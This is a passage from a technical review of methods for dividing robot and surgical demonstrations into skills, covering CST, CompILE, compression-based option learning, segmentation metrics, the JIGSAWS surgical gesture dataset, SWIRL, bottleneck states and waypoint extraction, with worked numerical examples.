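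CST gives each skill the goal of reaching a state from which the next skill can start. This goal depends on where the demonstration was cut and is not an inference about the demonstrator. CST then compares recordings from the last skill backward and merges two skills when a single model explains both better than separate models do. The merged skills form a tree because recordings that end the same way may begin differently.

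In the robot experiment, an operator steered a wheeled robot through a door and up to a panel, which the robot then pressed. The researchers discarded three of the twelve recordings because of noisy sensor data. The other nine all divided sensibly, and eight merged into a single chain of six skills. The researchers forced a cut whenever the operator switched between controlling the hand and driving, so CST did not have to find all of the boundaries itself. In informal tests without this rule, CST found similar skills with slightly different boundaries.

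Pauses also caused trouble in four recordings. The robot stood still for a while after opening the door, and CST returned a "wait skill", which the researchers removed by hand before merging. In Niekum and colleagues' simulation, the robot's controllers paused between steps, so the researchers deleted the pauses beforehand to avoid giving the algorithm an unfair advantage. The length of a pause alone does not show whether it marks a boundary.

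### Learned codes and clustered features

Both of these methods specify in advance what form a change takes. A neural network can learn a suitable representation instead. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li et al., 2018) trains one to divide a recording into segments and summarize each in a *latent code*. A second network is trained to reproduce the segment's actions from the states and the code. If a boundary comes too late, one code covers parts of two different activities, and the reproduction gets worse. Training makes small adjustments, which cannot move a boundary from one step to the next, so the network assigns a probability to each possible boundary and training shifts these probabilities gradually.

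CompILE found the correct task boundaries without labels in a two-dimensional environment with several tasks and in a continuous control task. It also worked on sequences longer than those in its training data. A reinforcement learner could then use the second network's policies by choosing among the codes. This learner could learn from sparse rewards, while learners without such policies struggled.

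A simpler approach compares sensor readings directly. *Bottom-Up Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Stone and Zhu, 2021) uses *agglomerative clustering*, which starts with short pieces and repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbors. Suppose five pieces have average readings of 1.0, 1.1, 5.0, 5.2 and 1.2. Merging the first two and then the next two leaves three segments. The last segment resembles the first, but they are not neighbors, so they are not merged. A later comparison of all the segments can still group them as the same skill.

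Zhu, Stone and Zhu look for patterns that recur across different tasks and train a policy for each pattern. All their demonstrations took less than 30 minutes to record. Skills found across several tasks raised the average success rate by 8% compared with skills found in each task separately, which supports the idea that recurring patterns are worth reusing.

### The case for compression

Likelihood alone does not reward recurrence, so skills can collapse as options do, into one for the whole recording or one for every action. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) therefore adds a penalty based on *minimum description length*, the principle that the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data. For data $\mathcal{D}$ and a model $\theta$, that length is

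$$L(\mathcal{D})=\underbrace{L(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)}_{\text{message}}+\underbrace{L(\theta)}_{\text{model}}$$

The model defines the skills, and the message lists the skills needed to reproduce the recordings.

Suppose a robot has eight actions, $a$ to $h$, and two routines. It fetches a cup by performing $a,b,c,d$ and wipes a table by performing $e,f,g,h$. Each recording shows eight routines in a row, or 32 actions, and there are 256 recordings, one for every possible sequence of routines. We could describe the recordings with one skill per action, one per routine or one per recording.

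Likelihood gives no reason to prefer the routines, because all three ways of cutting the recordings give the same likelihood if the policy that selects skills can depend on the previous action. With one skill per action, $b$ always follows $a$, so the only uncertainty is which routine comes next, and each recording has a probability of $(1/2)^8=1/256$. With one skill per routine, the policy makes the same eight choices. With one skill per recording, it makes a single choice among 256 skills.

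The descriptions differ in length, however. An optimal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an item of probability $p$. Suppose the code for each skill depends only on how often that skill occurs overall. Each single-action skill takes 3 bits, so the message for one recording takes 96 bits. Each routine takes 1 bit, so the message takes 8. A whole recording is one of 256 equally common skills, so it needs 8 bits. Defining the skills takes another 3 bits for every action they contain, ignoring the marks that show where each definition ends.

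| Skills | Message, all recordings (bits) | Model (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per action | 24,576 | 24 | 24,600 |
| One per routine | 2,048 | 24 | 2,072 |
| One per recording | 2,048 | 24,576 | 26,624 |

The routines give by far the shortest total length, but only because we counted both the model and the message. The paper's method, LOVE, does not directly minimize the length of the model. In this example, a penalty on the message alone would rule out single-action skills but leave the routines tied with the whole recordings. The paper relies on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions, and leaves a direct penalty on the model to future work. The result also depends on the code. If the code could use the previous action, single-action skills would also take only 8 bits per recording, and the penalty on the message would no longer exclude them.

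*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) builds on this approach. A language model proposes an initial segmentation, and a similar penalty then favors merging the pieces into fewer skills and choosing among them with more confidence. The method also caps the number of skills, and a cap below 256 would rule out the 256 whole-recording skills in the example.

Short descriptions also seem to predict when skills will help a reinforcement learner. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compares four environments using a measure of how hard their solutions are to compress:

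| Environment | Incompressibility | Experience needed with LOVE's skills, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but four environments is a small sample. The last column also cannot show cases where the skills increased the experience needed, because the researchers set the ratio to 1 whenever the skills failed to reduce it.

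### Scoring a segmentation

If a person has marked the correct segments, there are several ways to score a program's answer. *Frame accuracy* is the proportion of time steps with the correct label. The *edit score* ignores duration and compares only the order of the segments. If $G$ is the true list of labels and $P$ the predicted list, then

$$\text{edit score}=100\left(1-\frac{d(G,P)}{\max(|G|,|P|)}\right)$$

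where $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

*F1 at an overlap threshold* considers order and timing together. The overlap between two segments is the time they share divided by the time they cover between them. A predicted segment counts as correct if its overlap with a true segment of the same label reaches the threshold, often 50%, and each true segment can be matched only once. With $TP$ correct segments, $FP$ unmatched predictions and $FN$ missed true segments,

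$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

These scores can disagree sharply. For example, a robot might spend 40 frames of a 100-frame recording reaching, then 20 grasping and 40 carrying. A program labels every frame correctly except 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90, which it labels "grasp". Its frame accuracy is 94%, but the six errors break the recording into 15 segments instead of three, and a robot that executed them would try to grasp seven times. Recovering the true list takes 12 deletions, so the edit score is only 20. At a 50% threshold, only the real grasp matches, and F1 is 11%.

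The edit score can be misleading in the other direction. A program that assigns 10 frames to reaching, 80 to grasping and 10 to carrying gets the order right and scores 100, although it mislabels 60% of the frames.

Methods that discover skills without labels also require matching their skills to the human-labeled ones before computing any of these scores. *Boundary F1* avoids this step because it checks only whether each predicted boundary falls within a set time of a true one. All of these scores depend on the reference annotation, and people can reasonably mark the same task at different levels of detail.

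### Pauses and contact

Many robot datasets can be divided with a simple rule, such as cutting whenever the gripper opens or closes, or whenever the arm stops. Researchers use similar rules to choose keyframes. These rules work well when each step moves an object from one place to another, but they can fail on tasks that involve sustained contact.

*Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers four such tasks. To insert a battery, the demonstrator slides it along a spring, tilts it and pushes it into place without letting go, so a gripper rule would miss both changes. To drive a screw, the demonstrator has to release and regrasp it several times because the robot's wrist can't turn far enough. A gripper rule would cut at every regrasp, even though the screw's motion stays the same. Hu and colleagues say that rules based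 on speed are also unreliable, because contact steps are short, measurement noise is large compared with the movement, and people pause in the middle of a step.

Their method ignores speed. Any small movement of a rigid object combines a rotation about some axis with a translation along it, as when a screw turns. The method computes the directions of rotation and translation and proposes a boundary when either direction changes and doesn't change back in the next block of data. It then merges neighboring segments with similar directions and absorbs any segment with almost no net movement, which removes most pauses.

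Hu and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 20 recordings, removing pauses in the same way for all of them. The table shows boundary F1 at three time tolerances.

| Cuts based on | Within 0.2 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Changes in the signal over time | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Errors in reconstructing screw motions | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
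| Errors in reconstructing waypoints | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The lead over the second method is small compared with the variation between recordings (a standard deviation of about 0.45 at the strictest tolerance). All four methods were much worse at placing a boundary to within a fifth of a second than at finding its rough location.

### Touch

Some steps in a demonstration involve little visible movement. When a person pulls a cable tight before pressing it into a clip, for example, the camera image barely changes, but the force on the fingers rises. In *TacUMI*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a handheld gripper that records touch, force and position, and used it to collect demonstrations of mounting a cable in three clips. They trained a network on human labels for five conditions: idle, grasped, under a linear force, under torque and released. They also tested the network on recordings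 of a remotely controlled robot, which were not used in training.

| Sensors | Frame accuracy, handheld gripper | Frame accuracy, robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 76% | 23% |
| Camera and position | 82% | 47% |
| Camera and force | 86% | 66% |
| Camera and touch | 91% | 75% |
| Camera, touch and force | 94% | 92% |
| All four | 94% | 91% |

Touch and force data improved accuracy on the handheld recordings and helped far more on the robot, which looks different on camera but exerts similar forces. However, the network learned from labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a program could find these steps without labels.

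A program can also miss a whole step and still have high frame accuracy. The "released" condition had the lowest F1 of the five, because it usually lasts only two to five frames. A handheld demonstration takes about 70 seconds, or nearly 1,200 frames. Even with three releases of five frames each, missing all of them would lower accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points.

### Learned codebooks and vision-language models

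A *codebook* is a fixed list of codes that a network learns to use to summarize its input. In *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026) look for boundaries by measuring how clearly each step belongs to one code. Their method, LOKI, converts the step's distances from the codes into probabilities and computes their entropy. With four codes, a step equally far from all of them has an entropy of 2 bits. If its squared distance is 0.1 from one code and 5 from each of the others, the entropy is about 0.2 bits.

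Training uses a label for each recording's overall task, which draws steps found in only one task toward that task's codes. Steps common to several tasks tend to fall between codes and have higher entropy. A sudden change in entropy therefore marks a switch between shared and task-specific behavior. But two consecutive shared skills may both have high entropy, so LOKI makes finer cuts where a second network's reconstruction error suddenly rises. It then removes a cut if the segments on either side fall into the same cluster.

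The resulting skills are consistent partly because LOKI picks one standard sequence of skills for each task and forces every recording of that task to follow it. If one person fills a kettle before lighting the stove and another fills it afterward, the final labels cannot show that difference.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can both find the segments in a demonstration and name them. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to describe the steps in a demonstration, and the descriptions then serve as training data for a robot's controller. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one to divide the demonstration into clips. The model receives frames from a recording, proposes boundaries and writes a caption for each clip. Another model checks whether the clip is continuous, fits with its neighbors and matches its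 caption, and sends bad clips back for correction. A language model then groups the captions into a list of skills, so "grab the can" and "pick up the cup" can become examples of the same skill.

The checked clips are used to train the robot, which then produces new recordings to cut. On the simulated RoboCasa benchmark, the success rate rose from 7.5% for the original controller to 18.75% in the first round of MobiAgent and 27.5% in the third, then leveled off. The first increase is hard to attribute to segmentation because MobiAgent also added a planner and failure detection. The later increase is better evidence that the clips helped training, but it doesn't measure how accurate their boundaries were.

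Hu and colleagues' experiments show that task success can depend on more than where the demonstrations are cut. With complete demonstrations, their full method succeeded in 20 of 20 forward trials. A version with the same cuts but a cruder model of the movement within each segment succeeded in 15.

Training on overlapping segments can also make exact boundaries less important. In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent proposes the cuts, but each skill's training data also include the end of the previous skill, so its policy can take over a little early or from an imperfect position. With twelve demonstrations of each of five long tasks, the system succeeded in 50% of trials when the objects had moved, compared with 10% for a single policy trained on the whole task. The system also chose among several policies for each skill, so the overlap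 accounts for an unknown share of this improvement.

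## Gestures and subtasks in robotic surgery

Robotic surgery is one of the best-annotated fields for testing task decomposition. The surgeon moves two hand controllers and the robot's instruments copy the movements, so the robot can record its own motion. Surgeons also train on short exercises whose parts already have names, which gives annotators a starting vocabulary. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021) describes three of these exercises (suturing, knot tying and needle passing) as standard modules in most surgical training.

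### From procedures to motion primitives

Researchers describe an operation at several levels. The table follows the hierarchy in *COMPASS* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2022), with suturing as the example.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A complete treatment | Removing the prostate |
| Step | One stage of the procedure | Reconnecting the bladder to the urethra |
| Task | An activity within a step | Suturing |
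| Gesture | A short movement with a purpose | Pushing the needle through the tissue |
| Motion primitive | A basic action that changes what an instrument touches or holds | Grasping the needle with the left instrument |

A gesture has a purpose, unlike a motion primitive, which has only a physical effect. In *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery* (2023), two expert surgeons broke the gesture of pushing the needle into three primitives: the needle touches the fabric, the right instrument pushes it, and the left instrument grasps it. Annotators infer a gesture's purpose from video, so their interpretation may differ from what the surgeon intended.

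### The JIGSAWS dataset

Most research on surgical gestures uses JIGSAWS, a public dataset from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot. Eight surgeons used the robot on a physical training model and produced 103 usable recordings: 39 of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. According to *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017), four of the surgeons had less than 10 hours of experience with surgical robots, two had 10 to 100 hours, and two had more than 100. For each of the four stitches in the suturing task, a surgeon passes a needle through mock tissue between two marked points, pulls it out with the left instrument and hands it to the right one.

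The robot recorded 19 values for each of its two hand controllers and two instruments, including position, orientation, speed and gripper angle. This gives 76 values at every moment, along with video. One annotator, advised by a surgeon, marked the start and end of each gesture, using a vocabulary of 15 gestures. Ten of these occur in suturing, including "positioning needle", "pulling suture with left hand" and "loosening more suture".

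There are two standard ways to test a program on these recordings. *Leave-one-supertrial-out* withholds one recording from each surgeon, so the program has trained on other recordings of every surgeon. *Leave-one-user-out* withholds all of one surgeon's recordings, which makes it harder because surgeons differ in style as well as skill. Van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov (2021) regard the second test as the gold standard. In *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery*, they report that an early hidden Markov model labeled 82.2% of suturing frames correctly in the first test and 74.0% in the second. With only eight surgeons, however, a fall of 16 percentage points in accuracy on one unusual surgeon lowers the average by two points, which is as large as the gap between many competing methods.

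### Recognizing labeled gestures

Supervised methods learn from the annotator's labels. The hidden Markov model from 2009 represented each gesture by several hidden states, so the beginning of a movement could look different from its end. But the next state in such a model depends only on the current one. A *skip-chain conditional random field* also compares moments a fixed distance apart, which helps when the previous instant gives little information about the current gesture.

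Neural networks extended this span further. A *temporal convolutional network* applies filters to short windows of the recording and stacks them in layers, so that higher layers cover longer stretches. In *dilated* convolution, the gap between a filter's input frames grows from layer to layer. With three input frames per filter and a gap that doubles at each layer, ten layers cover 2,047 frames, or more than three minutes at ten frames per second. *Attention* lets a network compare any moment in the recording with any other.

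The table gives suturing scores that van Amsterdam and colleagues collected, all with one surgeon held out. The edit score, as defined for skill segmentation, compares only the order of the gestures.

| Method | Year | Data | Accuracy (%) | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 2009 | Motion | 74.0 | Not reported |
| Skip-chain conditional random field | 2015 | Motion | 81.7 | Not reported |
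| Image network without a temporal model | 2016 | Video | 74.0 | 37.7 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 2016 | Video | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| Two-way recurrent network | 2019 | Motion | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Dilated convolution with attention | 2020 | Video | 90.1 | 89.9 |

The two methods from 2016 show the effect of modeling time. Both used the same kind of image features, but the temporal network more than doubled the edit score and raised accuracy by only about seven points. Without it, the program labeled many individual frames correctly but still split the task into far too many segments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues caution that some improvements in the edit score may come from sampling the recording less often, which leaves fewer chances to insert a false gesture. Most of the methods use later frames to label earlier ones, so they could not run during an operation without changes.

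These scores are out of date, since the comparison ends in 2020. *Recognition and Prediction of Surgical Gestures and Trajectories Using Transformer Models* (2022) applied a transformer, a network built mainly from attention, to the motion data from the same 39 suturing recordings. Recent accuracy figures for JIGSAWS are often for classifying the surgeon's skill, which is a different problem, so they do not belong in this table.

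Labeling takes a lot of work, so researchers have also tried to use fewer labels. A 2019 method first trained a recurrent network to model unlabeled motion, then trained it to recognize gestures. The network reached 70.4% accuracy with one labeled recording and 82.4% with seven.

### Changes that recur across surgeons

Without labels, a program needs another way to tell when one gesture has ended. In *Transition State Clustering* (TSC), Krishnan, Garg and colleagues look for changes in the dynamics of the movement, as Niekum and colleagues did, but keep only the changes that several recordings share.

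As in Niekum and colleagues' model, the motion within each piece approximately follows a linear rule. One way to find where the rule changes is to join neighboring states of the instruments into pairs $(x_t,x_{t+1})$ and fit a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the pairs as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Within one cloud, the best prediction of the next state is linear in the current one:

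$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}\mid x_t]=\mu_2+\Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}(x_t-\mu_1)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the cloud's average current and next states, $\Sigma_{11}$ is the covariance of the current states, and $\Sigma_{21}$ is the covariance between next and current states. Each cloud therefore corresponds to one linear rule, and the program marks a transition when the most probable cloud changes.

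The next stage groups transitions from all the recordings that occur in similar states at similar times. It uses a nonparametric prior closely related to BNIRL's, so the user does not set the number of groups. TSC then discards groups whose transitions come from too few recordings. Suppose eight surgeons all change their movement when the needle emerges from the tissue, and one of them also drops the needle and picks it up again. TSC keeps the change that all eight share and discards the one that only a single surgeon made. This is useful if the drop was a slip, but the same rule would discard a good recovery technique that only one surgeon demonstrated.

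On noisy synthetic data, TSC recovered the true structure more accurately than five alternatives. Across 67 JIGSAWS recordings, it found 73% of the transitions that experts had marked in suturing and 83% in needle passing. These percentages do not account for any extra transitions it may have proposed. TSC also used human annotations of when an instrument grasped the needle and when the needle penetrated the tissue, which made the task easier because these events nearly define some of the gestures.

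A 2016 extension took its visual features from a pretrained image network instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report its agreement with human labels as *normalized mutual information*, which is 0 when knowing one segmentation gives no information about the other and 1 when the two match perfectly. The score was 0.31 with motion alone, 0.16 with video alone and 0.63 with both, so the two kinds of data evidently carry different information about where gestures change. Overall, unsupervised methods still performed much worse than supervised ones. One that grouped similar frames was 49.7% accurate on suturing, about 20 points below the recurrent network given one labeled recording.

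### Turning segments into rewards

A robot that has a list of transitions still needs to learn how to reach them. *HIRL* (2016) proposed using the segments to build local rewards, on the grounds that a robot learning to suture benefits from considering the problem one stitch at a time. *Sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning* (SWIRL), from the same group as TSC, developed this idea further. It is a different method from the SWIRL for animal behavior described earlier.

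SWIRL first finds the regions where transitions cluster, much as TSC does, and keeps only those that every demonstration passes through. It assumes that all the demonstrations succeeded and visited the regions in the same order. Each segment then gets a reward for approaching the center $\mu_i$ of the next region:

$$R_i(s)=-(s-\mu_i)^{\top}C_i\,(s-\mu_i)$$

The matrix $C_i$ determines how heavily SWIRL penalizes each kind of deviation. If the recording also includes actions, SWIRL can fit $C_i$ by inverse reinforcement learning. If it contains only states, SWIRL uses the inverse covariance of the states in the segment, so it penalizes deviations most in directions where the demonstrator varied least.

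This choice can penalize sideways errors much more than errors along the direction of travel. Suppose an instrument moves 100 mm in a straight line at constant speed, straying sideways with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Its positions along the line have a standard deviation of about 29 mm because it was traveling. The penalty is then about 0.12 for stopping 10 mm short, but 25 for ending 10 mm to one side. Staying on the line might matter that much, as it does when cutting, or the demonstrator might just have taken a direct route.

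To learn a policy, SWIRL extends the state with a count of the regions already reached, like the flag in the corridor example. The regions come in a fixed order, so one counter is enough, and $k$ segments multiply the number of states by only about $k$.

An experiment with a simulated car shows why the counter matters. The car had to park between two obstacles without observing its own speed, so its position alone did not show whether it was pulling forward or reversing. After 250,000 training steps, SWIRL succeeded in 95% of attempts and ordinary reinforcement learning in less than 10%, while behavior cloning and learning from a single inferred reward never succeeded. In another version, with speed visible, the researchers changed how the car responded to steering. The cloned policy fell from 95% success to zero, while the version of SWIRL that uses only states lost 16%. Its subgoals were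 fixed in space, so they remained useful under the new dynamics, but an obstacle placed on a subgoal would make it unusable.

The researchers also tested SWIRL on a da Vinci robot. In the first task, the robot had to grasp a sheet of surgical gauze, lift it and pull it flat. SWIRL divided 15 demonstrations into reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning. Each attempt's score adds up how uneven the gauze was throughout, so values closer to zero are better.

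| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | -8,210 |
| Behavior cloning of the whole task | -7,591 |
| Behavior cloning of each segment | -3,516 |
| SWIRL, starting from the cloned segments | -3,110 |

Dividing the demonstrations produced about nine-tenths of the improvement over whole-task cloning, before the robot learned anything from the inferred rewards. When the robot learned from the rewards without starting from the cloned policies, it completed only the first two steps.

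The rewards helped more in the second task, cutting along a line marked on gauze. From five demonstrations on straight lines, SWIRL inferred one segment for moving to the start and another for following the line. On a straight line, SWIRL's average tracking error was 0.21 cm, about the same as a cloned policy's 0.23 cm. On a curve with a radius of 3 cm, SWIRL's error was 0.57 cm and the cloned policy's was 3.03 cm. SWIRL's 25 practice episodes account for some of this difference, but its second reward was also based on distance from the line, so it still applied when the line curved. In a separate test on mixed curves and straight lines, the robot succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

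### Disagreement about the labels

The recognition scores treat JIGSAWS's gesture labels as correct, yet other people have difficulty reproducing them. Hutchinson and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. If annotators disagree on 20% of frames and chance would produce 80%, alpha is 0.75. Three annotators labeled some of the recordings in three ways: by gesture, by motion primitive, and by *context*, which records what each instrument is touching and holding and the state of the needle or thread.

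| Task | Context | Motion primitives | Gestures | Their gestures and JIGSAWS's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Needle passing | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Knot tying | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The annotators' gesture labels matched those in JIGSAWS 27%, 35% and 65% of the time. The best networks in the earlier table matched about 90% of the suturing labels, even for a surgeon who was not in the training data. The comparison is loose because the annotators worked on all three tasks. Still, a network trains on many examples of the original annotator's decisions, while a new annotator has mainly the written definitions. High accuracy may therefore show that the network has learned one person's labeling habits, and it is weak evidence that surgery naturally divides at the labeled boundaries.

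Annotators agree more easily on context because they can see it directly, whereas marking the end of a gesture often requires anticipating what the surgeon will do next. In COMPASS, annotators therefore label only the context, and a program derives the motion primitives from its changes. For example, suppose the right instrument holds a needle that has passed through a ring. If the left instrument then also holds the needle, the program records a left grasp. It records a release when the right instrument no longer holds the needle, and a pull when the needle leaves the ring.

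Six types of primitive (touch, untouch, grasp, release, push and pull) cover all the tasks in COMPASS. Because these types don't depend on the exercise, Hutchinson and colleagues could combine JIGSAWS with two other datasets, giving 286 recordings in total. The derived primitives matched those the annotators marked directly in only 18% to 64% of samples, depending on the annotator and task. But the annotators disagreed so much about primitives that these figures are weak evidence of which labels were wrong.

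Gesture datasets are hard to combine because they use different sets of labels. JIGSAWS has ten labels for suturing, while another suturing dataset has six, including one for "no gesture". DESK divides moving a block between pegs into seven parts. V-RASTED, which covers a similar exercise with rings, has three labels for successful actions and three for kinds of failure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the best level of detail may depend on the use. A robot assistant might not need exact boundaries between gestures, but a robot that operates by itself has to know how one action leads into the next.

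### Skill, patients and autonomy

Gesture labels let a teacher locate a problem within an exercise, which total time cannot do. The two surgeons who broke gestures into primitives did so to define an ideal sequence for each gesture that a trainee's movements can be compared with. Some programs predict skill directly from video. *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation* (2026) reports 95.45% accuracy on JIGSAWS, but calls this training accuracy, so it does not show how accurately the program would rate a new surgeon. *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) notes that skill-assessment results vary considerably by task and test protocol. JIGSAWS has only two surgeons with more than 100 hours of experience, so a program could score well by recognizing those two people.

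In real operations, gestures may also be related to how patients recover. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (2025) is about the step of prostate removal in which the surgeon tries to spare nearby nerves. Ten minutes of this step contain about 270 gestures, averaging two seconds each. Earlier work found that the gestures surgeons used in this step were related to patients' rates of erectile dysfunction afterward. This does not show that changing the gestures would change the outcome, because difficult anatomy could affect both.

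Roboticists use the same structure to divide up control. *SurgicAI* (2024), a platform for training surgical policies, splits suturing into subtasks, each with its own module. SRT-H (2025), by Kim and colleagues, applies hierarchical, *language-conditioned* imitation learning to gallbladder removal on pig tissue. A language-conditioned policy receives an instruction in words along with its sensor data, so the instruction can select a step much as an option label does. Training such a policy requires demonstrations paired with instructions, whereas TSC and SWIRL have to find the steps in the movement itself.

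## Keyframes, waypoints and bottleneck states

SWIRL reduces each segment of a surgical demonstration to a region that the robot should reach. Other methods skip full segmentation, which requires a label for every moment, and keep only a few important states. They differ in which states they treat as important. *Bottlenecks* are states that successful paths have to cross. *Waypoints* are states from which one can rebuild the whole path. *Keyframes* mark moments when something about the task seems to change, such as the robot's grip on an object.

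### Bottlenecks

The usual example of a bottleneck is a doorway. Suppose two rooms of five by five cells share a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle. Counting each direction separately, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible trips from one room cell to another. In 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 of them, about 51%, the start and destination are in different rooms, so every path goes through the doorway. An agent that can reach the doorway from any cell can complete the first part of each of these trips.

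McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that appear in an agent's successful attempts but not in its failures. *Diverse density* comes from a branch of machine learning in which a label applies to a group of items instead of a single one. Here the group is all the states in one attempt, and the label is success or failure. Let $k(s,c)$ be 1 when $s$ and $c$ are the same state and fall toward 0 as they get farther apart. In its standard form, the score of a candidate state $c$ is

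$$DD(c)=\prod_{\text{successes }i}\Big[1-\prod_{s\in i}\big(1-k(s,c)\big)\Big]\;\prod_{\text{failures }j}\;\prod_{s\in j}\big(1-k(s,c)\big)$$

An attempt that visits $c$ contributes a factor of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent starts in the left room and its goal is in the right one, the starting cell scores 0 after a single failure. The doorway scores close to 1 if the failed attempts stayed well away from it. But the goal also scores highly, because every success reaches it and no failure does, so the user has to exclude the area around it.

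Demonstration sets often contain no failures. Without failures, the second product drops out, and every state that appears in all the demonstrations, including the start state, gets the top score.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, raise two other objections. The agent has to succeed at least once, and usually many times, before the method can find anything, and it finds only bottlenecks on the way to that particular goal. They propose to score each state $v$ by its *betweenness*, which covers trips between all pairs of states:

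$$B(v)=\sum_{s\neq t\neq v}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\,w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that pass through $v$, and $w_{st}$ is the weight given to the trip from $s$ to $t$. A state becomes a subgoal if its score is at least as high as those of its immediate neighbors.

With every weight set to 1, the doorway in the two rooms scores 1,250, but the cell just in front of it on either side scores about 1,291. Each of these cells is on the 1,200 trips between the other 24 cells of its room and the 25 cells of the other room. It is also on 48 trips to or from the doorway and the equivalent of about 43 trips within its own room, after dividing credit among equally short paths. The rule therefore selects these two cells instead of the doorway, as Şimşek and Barto also found in their two-room grid. This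 makes little difference to a robot learning to get around, but anyone who reads the selected cells as the robot's goals would conclude that it was trying to reach the cell in front of the doorway.

A state's betweenness depends on the path weights as much as on the layout. If only trips within the left room count, the doorway scores 0. In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position let the player set up a fork, which threatens to win in two places at once. Another grid had no obstacles, but the penalty for leaving some cells was 100 times that for leaving others. The low-penalty gaps between high-penalty regions had the highest betweenness. Methods that look for weakly connected parts of the map miss these gaps, because the cells there are connected to their neighbors just as they are elsewhere.

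An agent with skills for reaching these subgoals learned much faster than one with only basic actions. Skills for reaching randomly chosen states helped less, so the choice of subgoals accounts for some of the gain. However, betweenness describes the environment, not the demonstrator. Anyone walking between the two rooms goes through the doorway, whether or not they planned their route around it, so we need experiments on people to find out whether they choose bottlenecks as subgoals.

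### Waypoints

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask how few states are enough to reconstruct a recorded movement. A robot arm's controller can follow a straight line, so a policy only needs to predict where each line ends. Making fewer predictions gives the policy fewer chances to drift from the demonstration.

Their method, Automatic Waypoint Extraction (AWE), looks for the smallest set of waypoints $W$ that satisfies

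$$\max_{x\in\tau}\;\min_{\hat x\in f(W)}\|x-\hat x\|\le\eta$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded path, $f(W)$ is the path made by joining the waypoints with straight lines, and $\eta$ is the largest error the user will accept. The researchers use the maximum error instead of the average because a path can be accurate on average and still miss the one position that matters, such as the place where the gripper has to close.

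AWE chooses its waypoints from the recorded states, which makes dynamic programming possible. Let $n(i,j)$ be the smallest number of straight pieces that cover the recording from state $i$ to state $j$:

$$n(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if one line stays within } \eta\\ \min_{i<k<j}\big[n(i,k)+n(k,j)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program stores each answer so that it never solves the same stretch twice.

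Suppose an arm passes through (0, 0), (1, 0.1), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and $\eta=0.2$. A straight line from the first position to the last misses the corner at (2, 0) by 1.41, so the program has to split the path. It tries each position in between:

| Split at | Pieces before | Pieces after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The best split is at the corner, so the waypoints are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). With $\eta=0.05$, the small wobble at (1, 0.1) also becomes a waypoint, and with $\eta=1.5$, only the two endpoints remain. The user's choice of $\eta$ therefore largely determines how many states count as important. Shi and colleagues suggest aiming for about one waypoint per eight recorded steps.

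To train a policy, they label every recorded moment with the next waypoint, so the shorter list of targets doesn't reduce the amount of training data. They added AWE to ACT, an existing method that predicts actions in chunks, and tested it on tasks for two robot arms:

| Task | ACT success (%) | With waypoints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer, simulated, scripted demonstrations | 86 | 99 |
| Cube transfer, simulated, human demonstrations | 50 | 71 |
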